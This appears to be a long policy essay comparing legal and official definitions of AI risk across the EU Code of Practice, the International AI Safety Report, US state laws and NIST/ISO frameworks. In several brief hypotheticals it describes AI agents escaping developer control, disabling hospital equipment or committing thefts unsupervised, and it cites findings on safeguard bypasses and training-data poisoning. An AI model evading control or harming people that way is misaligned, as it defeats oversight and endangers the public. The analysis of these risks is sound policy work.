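The International AI Safety Report sorts risks by how the harm comes about. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the 2026 edition separates malicious use, in which someone deliberately causes harm with AI, from malfunctions, in which a system fails or behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Its systemic risks are broader harms to society from widespread use. The think tank IISD says malicious use includes biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, malfunctions include loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy.

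A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, describes the Act's systemic risks in more detail. It requires every signatory to assess four specified risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation.

| Example | EU Code of Practice | International AI Safety Report | Finance |
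|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon | Systemic, and on the list of four | Malicious use | Systemic only if the attack sets off failures across the financial system |
| AI replaces a large share of office workers | Not on the list of four, though a company could identify it as a risk to society | Systemic | Systemic only if, for example, mass defaults on loans bring down banks |
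| Many banks use similar models, which all sell the same assets at once | Not on the list of four; a draft named financial stability as an optional risk | Probably systemic | Systemic |

All four of the Code's risks belong under the Report's other two headings. Manipulation comes closest to overlapping with the Report's systemic risks, which include threats to human autonomy. But that section covers people gradually losing the habit of thinking for themselves, and the Report classifies deliberate manipulation as malicious use.

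The Act's definition would cover job loss fairly well. Only very capable models could replace a large share of office workers, the effect on the EU market would be very large, and it would spread through the businesses that adopted the models. The mismatch therefore comes more from the Code's list than from the Act. The drafters at one stage also preferred risks that a developer could assess. A company can test before release whether its model explains how to culture a pathogen, but it can't test how the model will affect employment over five years.

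Specialists who work on both documents know that "systemic risk" means something different in each, but an official in an employment ministry might not. The official could read in the Report that job losses are a systemic risk, learn that EU law requires AI companies to assess systemic risks, and reasonably conclude that the companies are assessing job losses.

### Six risks, then five, then four

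The Commission's AI Office chose independent experts without financial interests to chair the Code's drafting groups. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, Matthias Samwald the one on risk assessment and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. The chairs also held separate workshops with AI developers.

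| Version | Risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic | Discrimination and other rights risks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Discrimination is on the main list |
| December 2024 | The same, with automated research now part of "loss of human oversight" | Discrimination stays on the main list; signatories must consider privacy and abusive images |
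| March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | All on a list for "potential consideration" |
| July 2025 (final) | The same four | Signatories must consider fundamental rights when they identify further risks |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) did not settle what makes a risk systemic, and included questions for readers about which criteria to use and what to do about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and intimate images made without consent.

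The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published five weeks later, gave some criteria for selecting risks: whether major international documents, including the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, recognised the risk, and whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess it. Large-scale illegal discrimination was still on the main list. The chairs worried that employers and others might use one model for important decisions about huge numbers of people, and that the model might pass its discriminatory patterns on to many products.

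In a note added to this draft, the AI Office wrote that "systemic risk" needed to be interpreted the same way for all developers, including those that did not sign the Code, and that the list of risks might therefore belong in the AI Office's own guidelines. Star had observed that regulators tend to take control of the precise version of a shared term, and the AI Office was considering doing so while the Code was still being drafted.

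The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed discrimination from its main list of systemic risks. The chairs wrote that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They stressed that some of the removed risks were serious, but thought that data protection law, platform law and the Act's rules for finished AI products dealt with them better.

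### What makes a risk "specific" to advanced models

The change depended on the word "specific" in the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read this requirement. The readings could differ on a case where a leading model ranks women below equally qualified men and older models do the same.

If "specific" means that the whole category of risk must be new, discrimination is not systemic, but nearly everything else on the list is also excluded, because older models can also give some help with cyberattacks and weapons. If it means that the level of risk must be considerably higher in advanced models, help with weapons qualifies, while discrimination qualifies only if advanced models make it more likely or more severe. On the broadest reading, the risk need only come from something advanced models can do,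 including ordinary tasks such as writing text, and discrimination easily qualifies.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader law, but they conclude that the middle reading fits the Act best. The Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if any ordinary ability counted. Their support for the drafters' narrow approach is somewhat more credible because it goes against their own preference.

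Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, which isn't binding, also gives the other side some support. It mentions "harmful bias and discrimination" alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and says that systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A biased model that thousands of employers use does more damage than an equally biased one that hardly anyone uses. But reach isn't a capability, so this doesn't fully answer the objection that the risk must be specific to what advanced models can do.

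Experts outside the drafting groups had read the Act more broadly. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 of them about ways to reduce four systemic risks taken from the Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful bias and discrimination. Only the weapons category appears unchanged on the final list, though the manipulation category could cover part of the concern about democracy.

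### The objections

In March 2025, 5Rights, ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other organisations and researchers wrote to the Commission about the third draft. Their letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), objected that the draft now let developers choose whether to look for risks to fundamental rights. Outside assessors would examine only the risks a developer had chosen, and businesses building products on a model might get no information about the others.

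They also disputed the legal reading, arguing that the risks need not follow from high-impact capabilities because Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model for its impact as well as its capabilities. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Article 51 determines which models the rules cover, while the definition containing the word "specific" determines which risks count.

Their practical argument is stronger. A small company that builds hiring software on someone else's model is responsible for its own product, but it didn't choose the training data and may not be able to trace the source of a bias. If 50 companies build on the same model, each may have to find the same fault separately. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators hold to a common standard instead of certifying every vehicle that contains one.

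Discrimination that spreads from one model into hundreds of products is also more like a banking crisis than help with a weapon is. Hacker and colleagues describe how a fault in a widely used model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time, because all three depend on it. A terrorist who uses a chatbot may cause far more deaths, but that harm doesn't need to spread from one part of a system to another.

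Defenders of the third draft had said it made compliance easy because many companies already used similar safety frameworks. The letter's signatories replied that only one of the frameworks mentioned in support of the draft seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. The four remaining risks resemble the companies' own priorities, since nearly all the frameworks that METR later compared cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and very few cover discrimination. METR also wrote a model framework for a hypothetical developer, based it mainly on the third draft, and used the same four risks as headings.

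The final Code partly reversed the change. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must list possible systemic risks from five areas, including fundamental rights. Companies may therefore no longer ignore discrimination, but they decide whether it meets the definition of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues doubt that risks other than the four specified ones will get much attention in practice.

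### Risk tiers that companies write themselves

The Code names the risks but does not specify the level at which each becomes unacceptable. Signatories have to define and justify their own measurable "systemic risk tiers" and describe the safeguards each tier would require. The third draft allowed them to define a tier by a model's capabilities, harmful outcomes or scenarios, expected harm, or a mixture of these. The first draft included a question about whether a standard for such tiers was emerging, and the final text still doesn't contain one.

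Company thresholds can therefore still differ under the Code, and two companies could each report that a model's cyber risk was acceptable after applying quite different tests. Carey objects that the Act leaves private companies to decide what systemic risk covers, and that this may create an appearance of regulation without settling the scope of the risks.

That criticism seems too harsh on one point, because the Code makes companies put their interpretation in writing for a regulator. They must notify the AI Office of their framework, which they must finalize at least two weeks before they put a model on the market. They must also record how and why they change it, and estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. A company that quietly loosened a tier would break its commitments, whereas under a purely voluntary framework it would mostly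 risk embarrassment.

The signatories still discuss these terms with the Commission in a joint taskforce. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, they used its third meeting to consider how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation and whether to combine the companies' forecasts into a single industry-wide forecast. The taskforce is a trading zone in Galison's sense, but the people who had complained about the list of risks are not members.

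### Signatures and enforcement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Aleph Alpha committed to the Code, according to BABL AI's *Second Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Released, Reflecting Stakeholder Feedback*. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

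Signatories that follow the Code are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way. Meta's complaint that the Code demands too much is compatible with civil society groups' complaint that it leaves requirements out, since a code can require extensive paperwork on four risks and very little on the rest.

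xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of nonconsensual sexual images of people on the social network X. Hacker and colleagues call this a nearly perfect example of a systemic risk that arises when a company combines a model with a platform. But the harm isn't one of the Code's four specified risks, so signing the Code did not commit xAI to treating such images as a systemic risk.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does cover such images on X. It also uses the term "systemic risk" but doesn't define it. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks in four areas: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, public debate and public security; and public health, gender-based violence and the protection of minors. Where a company builds a model into such a platform, officials presume that its assessment under the Digital Services Act also satisfies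 the AI Act, unless significant risks remain that the former doesn't cover. "Systemic risk" therefore has two meanings in EU law, and a company such as X may have to work with both.

The AI Act's duties have applied to newly released general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall. A 2025 Commission proposal would give the first stage of investigations into models inside very large platforms to the staff who enforce the Digital Services Act. Those staff would start from that Act's broader list of risks, so a harm such as Grok's images might get more attention than it would under the Code.

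### How the Report handles evidence and disagreement

Calling a risk systemic in the International AI Safety Report places no obligation on any company, which makes it easier for people who disagree about policy to work on the Report together. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The independent experts who wrote the Report had full discretion over its content.

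The *International AI Safety Report* can be published even when its contributors disagree. According to its November 2025 update (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), the panel gives only technical feedback and does not endorse any particular policy. The text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government, and the chair has final responsibility for it. A panel member can therefore object to a passage but not veto it, and a government can use the Report without accepting every finding.

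The quality of the evidence varies by type of risk. Researchers can measure some technical weaknesses directly. The 2025 update reports that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past a model's safeguards about half the time, and that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could give a model a hidden fault. It also acknowledges large gaps in knowledge of how well safeguards work in real use, partly because developers change their models faster than researchers can test them.

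Evidence on the Report's systemic risks is slower to arrive and harder to interpret. Researchers disagree about how far AI will replace office work, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Early signs suggested that total employment might not fall, although demand for beginners in creative professions was declining. Early findings also indicated that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the Report's description of AI's future path as "deeply uncertain".

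Governments have repeated the three categories, at least when describing the Report. *International AI safety report 2026*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, uses them to summarise the risks and gives the labour market as its example of a systemic one. The department also notes that the Report makes no specific policy recommendations, so judging the Report by how many laws adopt its categories would be unfair.

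The EU Code did not adopt the three categories, even though Bengio was involved in both documents, but it used the Report in other ways. The second draft's criteria for choosing risks included recognition in the interim edition. The chairs dropped the list of practical criteria, including the one about international recognition, from the third draft, which took its definition of "open-weight" models from the 2025 edition. Later that month, the civil society groups quoted the 2025 edition against the chairs because it counted biased outputs, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent among the harms that were "already well established".

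## "Catastrophic risk" in American state laws

California's legislators also drew on the International AI Safety Report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a bill on advanced AI, summarises all three of the Report's categories: malicious uses, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses. The bill became law later that month, but its findings mention only the first two. The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

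New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same definition, so a developer can use one legal meaning in three states. In ordinary speech, a catastrophe may be much larger than the legal definition requires, or may unfold too slowly to count as an incident. AI companies still use "catastrophic risk" in this ordinary sense too.

### From "mass casualties" to more than 50 people

The $500 million figure began as part of the definition of "hazardous capability" in an early version of SB 1047, the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The term meant a model's ability to make certain harms much easier to cause. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, those harms included at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The later text, the California Legislature's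 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), called these "critical harms" but did not define "mass casualties".

Newsom's main objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. After the veto, new bills kept harm thresholds but changed the figures. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion. California's new bill, SB 53, also started near 100 people, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but legislators had halved that number by September.

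The committee justified the bill's focus on certain causes by arguing that, before advanced models existed, a person would have needed expert knowledge to bring about any of them. In its discussion of the bill's scope, the committee gave no reason for choosing 50 people, or for the choice of 100 two months earlier.

Governor Kathy Hochul then had New York's act rewritten to follow the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), as City & State New York (2025) reported. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, as does the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's enacted definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

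| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act (New York, original 2025 text) | SB 53 (California, 2025), amended RAISE Act (New York, 2026) and SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| People | "Mass casualties", undefined | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million, except for weapons, where only mass casualties count | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
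| Must it be a single incident? | No | No | Yes |
| Causes | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes by a model with limited human oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity | The same kinds of weapons; serious crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Expert-level help with the same kinds of weapons; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model with no meaningful human oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control |
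| Exclusions | Information an ordinary person could reasonably get without a model the bill covers; harm from combined software to which the model did not materially contribute | No list, but a stricter test of the developer's responsibility where another person inflicts the harm | Information available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model; lawful federal activity; harm from combined software to which the model did not materially contribute |

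California and New York also do not count falls in share value toward their monetary thresholds. A model that caused a $5 billion stock market loss and no other damage would not reach the threshold in either state.

Lawmakers came to define catastrophic risk more exactly but attached weaker requirements to it. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain no such ban. They require the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, to report certain incidents and to follow their own published frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois was the first state to add independent safety audits.

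### Three incidents near the line

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and disables equipment in a hospital. Forty patients die, nobody else is seriously injured, and the damage comes to $200 million. These losses are below both thresholds for catastrophic risk, though eleven serious injuries would have brought the total to 51 and passed the casualty threshold. The developer must report the incident either way, because the laws separately define a "critical safety incident" to include any death or bodily injury from loss of control. California requires the report within 15 days and New York within 72 hours.

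If a terrorist had instead killed the same 40 people with a nerve agent that a model helped to make, nobody would have lost control of the model, so the duty to report would probably depend on whether the deaths were harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The developer could argue that 40 deaths are too few. The state's attorney general could reply that the attack might easily have killed hundreds, and that the law defines a risk, regardless of how many people die. The second reading seems better, but a company with 72 hours to decide whether to file a report could choose the first.

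Suppose an unsupervised agent commits 50,000 thefts of $30,000 each over a year, totaling $1.5 billion. Theft is a listed cause and the total exceeds $1 billion, but each theft is far below that threshold. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have covered this case because it counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", which makes it harder to argue that a year of thefts is one incident. SB 1047 would also have covered the case because it had no single-incident rule and its money threshold was half as high.

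In a third case, hackers use a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a power grid, directing it at every stage, and 200 people die in the blackout. The three current definitions count a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so they probably exclude this one. SB 1047 covered models that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure, and the July draft of SB 53 covered models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. This gap is much more serious than the one between 49 deaths and 51, because the exclusion applies however many people die.

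### A precise definition that people misread

People still interpret the term differently, even though its definition includes harm figures. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, lists the three causes as alternatives to those figures. On that reading, a model that gave expert help with a chemical weapon would pose a catastrophic risk even if the weapon could kill only five people. *Developments in Accountable AI*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school, defines the term in the same way. Both also give the threshold as "50 or more" people instead of more than 50, a difference that will rarely matter.

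The California committee's synopsis mentions "more than 50 deaths" but leaves out serious injuries, which the full definition on the next page includes. A legislator who read only the synopsis would wrongly conclude that an attack causing 10 deaths and 45 serious injuries fell below the threshold.

SB 53 contains two definitions of catastrophic risk. The definition for companies' safety frameworks concerns "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The definition for whistleblower protections has the same harm thresholds and causes but covers any foundation model from a frontier developer, including smaller ones. The law could therefore protect an employee responsible for safety who warns about a model that the company's framework doesn't need to mention.

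### What each developer still decides

None of these laws specifies which abilities make a model dangerous. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model "could pose a catastrophic risk". The California committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. New York's law requires the description to be "in detail", but it also lets the company set the thresholds.

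A developer using the legal definition of harm to set a threshold has to decide how likely the harm must be, because the laws require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". In a hypothetical case, one model has a 1 in 10 chance of contributing to an incident with 60 deaths, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to one with a million deaths. The expected number of deaths is 6 for the first model and 10 for the second. Under the same definition, one company could reasonably call the first risk material and dismiss the second as remote, while a competitor that cared more about the worst outcomes could give the second priority.

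The laws are more specific than some company policies about what a model's output should be compared with. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get without a covered model (one large enough for the bill to apply). *My takes on SB 1047* argues that this exclusion was very broad, because smaller chatbots already gave ordinary people access to nearly all the available information. SB 53 excludes only information that people can find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't use the exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This comparison is close to Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI, and stricter than Meta's question of whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

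The laws also make it harder for a company to ignore its own thresholds. In California, a large developer that fails to follow its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and it must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to the framework. Lawyers may respond by making the thresholds easier to meet. A company that promises little can comply fully, and the definition of catastrophic risk gives the state no direct way to object that a threshold is too high.

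### Legal and plain meanings at the same company

In a footnote to the July 2026 version of its main safety policy, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks.

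SB 53's and Anthropic's meanings of "catastrophic" differ in kind as well as size. If an escaped model stole $1.2 billion from one bank, the theft would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would hardly destabilise the world. If a small group gradually used AI to take control of several governments, the result could be catastrophic in Anthropic's sense even if it did not stem from a single incident or from any cause on California's list.

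OpenAI also keeps two documents, and only the newer one uses the states' figures. This lets staff concentrate on the worst dangers without rewriting the main policy whenever a state passes a law. But a reader who learns that a company considers catastrophic risk "low" needs to know which document that judgement comes from.

Anthropic's footnote gives that information to anyone who reads the policy closely, so the phrase is not a counterfeit boundary object for them. The footnote doesn't help someone who sees only a headline about one of the company's Risk Reports. The difference could also matter in court, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Anthropic wrote that a model's catastrophic risk was very low, it could be right about threats to civilisation and wrong about an incident with 60 casualties. The law exempts statements made in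 good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the footnote would be useful evidence for that defence.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

For federal law, Anthropic chose a definition much closer to the states'. In June 2026 it proposed letting governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposal listed four categories of catastrophic risk. By October the company had a confidential draft bill that included numbers, and Politico obtained a copy.

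Under the bill described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and their models. Evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finding that a model could cause about $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure about 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The department would then present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal agency could suspend the model's development or use.

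Anthropic had supported SB 53, and Politico noted that the draft federal bill's language resembled California's. But the numerical thresholds would matter much more in the federal bill. A California developer that wrongly places a risk below the threshold may publish an incomplete report, while under the draft the same mistake could leave the government unable to stop a release. If the bill also copied California's single-incident rule, a model that helped people kill 40 victims in each of a series of attacks could stay on the market.

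Anthropic uses a broad meaning of "catastrophic" in its own policy and a narrow one in a bill that would limit the government's power over it. The company has an obvious interest in a high threshold, but it also has a reasonable legal argument for one. A judge needs a definite standard, and an official with open-ended power to block "catastrophic" models could use it to punish a company for other reasons. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the draft contained "sensible policies" based on the June proposal.

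### For and against a numerical line

TechSpot objected that, by the draft's logic, "$999 million worth of damage and killing 49 people isn't really a problem". The same objection could be made to any numerical threshold, and a threshold doesn't imply that harm just below it is acceptable. But the example also shows a flaw in these laws, which treat casualties and money as alternatives and never add them together. The incident TechSpot describes falls below the threshold, while one with 51 serious injuries and no damage is above it. Legislators could fix this with a combined score, but they would then have to write a dollar value for a death into the law.

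The best argument for the numerical thresholds is that people outside a company can use them. "Mass casualties" could mean ten people to a hospital and ten thousand to a military planner, and a developer could choose its definition after seeing how many people died. With a figure in the law, the developer and the attorney general apply the same threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, so a company can prepare one set for both states, and a researcher can compare companies without first reconciling their definitions.

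The numerical thresholds are much easier to apply after an incident than before a release. Nobody can tell in advance whether a misused model will contribute to 45 deaths or 55, and even the most explicit attempts to model expected harm rely heavily on guesswork. Yet most of the duties that depend on the definition apply before any harm occurs, when a company assesses its models and writes its reports. A death after loss of control, which is the easiest harm to count, is reportable even if the toll is below 50.

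In SB 53, California's legislators dropped SB 1047's clause on harms "of comparable severity," which would have covered some of the cases that the new definition misses. Developers had reason to fear the clause in SB 1047, because misjudging what was comparable could have made a release illegal. It would be far less dangerous to them in SB 53, where the main consequence would be a longer report.

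They also made the definition harder to correct. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but it doesn't have to review "catastrophic risk". SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar threshold for inflation, but SB 53 doesn't. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $740 million in today's money, so losses that are smaller in real terms will gradually count as catastrophic even if the law doesn't change.

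## Three official definitions of risk: NIST, ISO and the EU

"Risk" has several official definitions, and many AI companies have to work with three of them at once. One is in the EU's AI Act. Another comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency whose AI guidance is voluntary. The third comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards are also voluntary, although auditors can certify that a company meets some of them.

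The EU's AI Act defines risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its AI Risk Management Framework, combines an event's probability with the "magnitude or degree of the consequences". ISO 31000, ISO's general risk management standard, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives".

| | EU AI Act | NIST | ISO 31000 |
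|---|---|---|---|
| Do good outcomes count? | No | Yes, though NIST also has a narrower version for harm alone | Yes |
| Whose harm or objectives count? | The Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights | Individuals, groups, organisations, society, the environment and the planet | The organisation that uses the standard |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | Legislators choose the category, and the developer then judges the risk that remains | The organisation, within the law | The organisation |

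NIST adapted part of its definition from ISO 31000 but uses objectives differently. Under ISO's definition, an organisation's objectives determine what counts as a risk, whereas in NIST's guidance they affect "risk tolerance", which is how much risk the organisation will bear to achieve them. A company that changed its objectives could therefore accept more risk under NIST's guidance, but the harm to other people would be just as large as before.

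ISO also has a guide for writers of product-safety standards, Guide 51, which defines risk in almost the same words as the AI Act. The disagreement is therefore more between engineers who want to stop products from hurting people and managers who want their organisation to meet its objectives than between Europe and everyone else.

The safety definition is easy to apply to a toaster, because engineers can count burns. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that the AI Act also applies it to fundamental rights, although "risk" suggests something measurable and protecting rights is partly qualitative.

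### One hiring tool, three answers

Suppose a company buys a tool to score job applicants, then compares the tool's mistakes with those of the recruiters who used to score them. The numbers are invented.

| Qualified applicants | Number | Wrongly rejected by recruiters | Wrongly rejected by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 200 | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) |
| Under 50 | 1,800 | 360 (20%) | 220 (12%) |
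| All | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 300 (15%) |

The tool makes fewer mistakes overall, but it wrongly rejects twice as many older applicants.

In the EU the tool is high-risk because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, regardless of these figures. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor tasks, but this tool doesn't qualify because it profiles people. The figures matter later, when the developer has to identify and reduce the tool's risks.

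Official summaries can obscure this. *Risk levels*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the formula of probability and severity and then describes the Act's levels of risk, so a reader could easily conclude that somebody calculates each product's risk to find its level. Ebers (2024) questions whether the Act is truly risk-based, partly because its categories are closed and defined in advance, it relies little on empirical evidence, and it doesn't weigh risks against benefits.

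Under NIST's framework, the answer depends on how the company uses the tool. The *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping would show whether the tool rejects people automatically or only decides whose application a recruiter reads first. If recruiters read every application anyway, few of the 80 older applicants may miss out on a job because of the tool.

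The company would then measure the tool against a human baseline, as in the table. NIST warns that harms may fall differently on different groups, and that the people harmed are not always users of the system. Here, the user is the employer, but the tool's mistakes can harm job applicants. NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so one company could keep the tool because total mistakes fell by a quarter, and another could drop it because mistakes about older people doubled. NIST does set an outer limit. For example, if severe harms are occurring, the company should stop using the system until it can manage the risk.

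Under ISO 31000, the company assesses risk against its own aims. If it mainly wants to fill jobs cheaply, the 80 rejections matter as possible lawsuits and lost talent, which it can weigh against the hours its recruiters save. If it wants a workforce of all ages, the rejections are a direct failure. The applicants lose just as much in both cases, but the assessment depends on the company's aims. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, partly corrects for this by requiring a separate assessment of a system's effects on individuals, groups and society where those effects could be large.

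### What a crosswalk can carry over

A company that sells the hiring tool in Europe and America may use a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another, to avoid doing the same paperwork three times. To make one, someone breaks each document into single requirements, groups those on the same subject, and decides whether each match is complete or partial. A careful crosswalk also links each match to the original clause and to the evidence that would satisfy it.

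*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) matches the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 in this way. The table below covers three of the subjects and adds evidence the hiring company might use for all three documents.

| Subject | EU AI Act | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Article 9 | Map and Measure | Clause 6.1 | Error rates by age |
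| Data | Article 10 | Map and Measure | Data controls in Annex A | A record of the past hiring decisions used in training |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | Govern, and how people and AI share the work | Oversight controls in Annex A | Rules on when a recruiter must review a rejection |

Evidence gathered for one framework can often be used for another, because a test of error rates by age is the same test whoever asks for it, but legal status doesn't carry over. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a sound system for managing AI, but not that a particular hiring tool complies with the AI Act. Under Article 40 of the Act, however, a developer who follows official "harmonised" standards will be presumed to comply with the requirements they cover, once the EU adopts those standards. The standards were late, which was one reason the EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties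 for hiring tools and other listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

Legislators can also give a voluntary framework legal force. Colorado's original AI law let companies use NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a defence in court, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A crosswalk that recorded that law's link to either framework in 2025 would have needed checking a year later, even if neither framework had changed.

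The documents also differ in scope. A company-wide policy on data quality might satisfy an ISO auditor, whereas Article 10 concerns the data behind one tool. Dhiman therefore describes the matches as many-to-many, since one policy may support the records for twenty tools and each tool may need evidence from several policies.

Matching names can be misleading too. *Regulating the Risks of AI*, by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, traces the term "impact assessment" to three origins. In the tradition that comes from American environmental law, the assessment informs the public before a project begins. In the second it is a weaker form of licensing, and in the third it is a company's private tool for managing itself. A crosswalk could put all three in one row, even though the first is written for the public and a company may never publish the third.

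A compliance lawyer can find out that the definitions differ, because they are all public. But a customer who sees "certified" on the hiring tool's website could make a more serious mistake by assuming that an official body has judged the tool to be low-risk, and then using it without the human oversight that EU law requires.

### Keeping the three verdicts apart

Dhiman proposes a "unified" taxonomy that compares the three documents without merging their conclusions about risk. It has five layers: the documents' purpose, what they govern, how they determine risk, which controls they require, and what evidence they accept. For the hiring tool, the purpose might be to protect people from discrimination, which leads to a company policy on fairness, a method of measuring bias, the duties in Article 10 and, finally, a written bias test. An auditor can follow the same links backwards from the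 test to the purpose.

The controls fall into eight domains: accountability, risk and impact assessment, data, transparency and records, human oversight, robustness and security, monitoring after release, and suppliers. Dhiman chose subjects that should stay the same when laws change. For example, when the EU postponed its deadline, a company using the scheme could have changed a date in the control layer without changing its bias tests.

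In the risk layer, the company records the rating under each of the three documents because, Dhiman argues, a good test result should never silently override a legal classification. If the hiring company rated its tool "high" under the Act but "low" under both NIST and ISO, the average would be fairly low. The company would still have all its legal duties under the Act, but anyone who saw only the average wouldn't know they existed.

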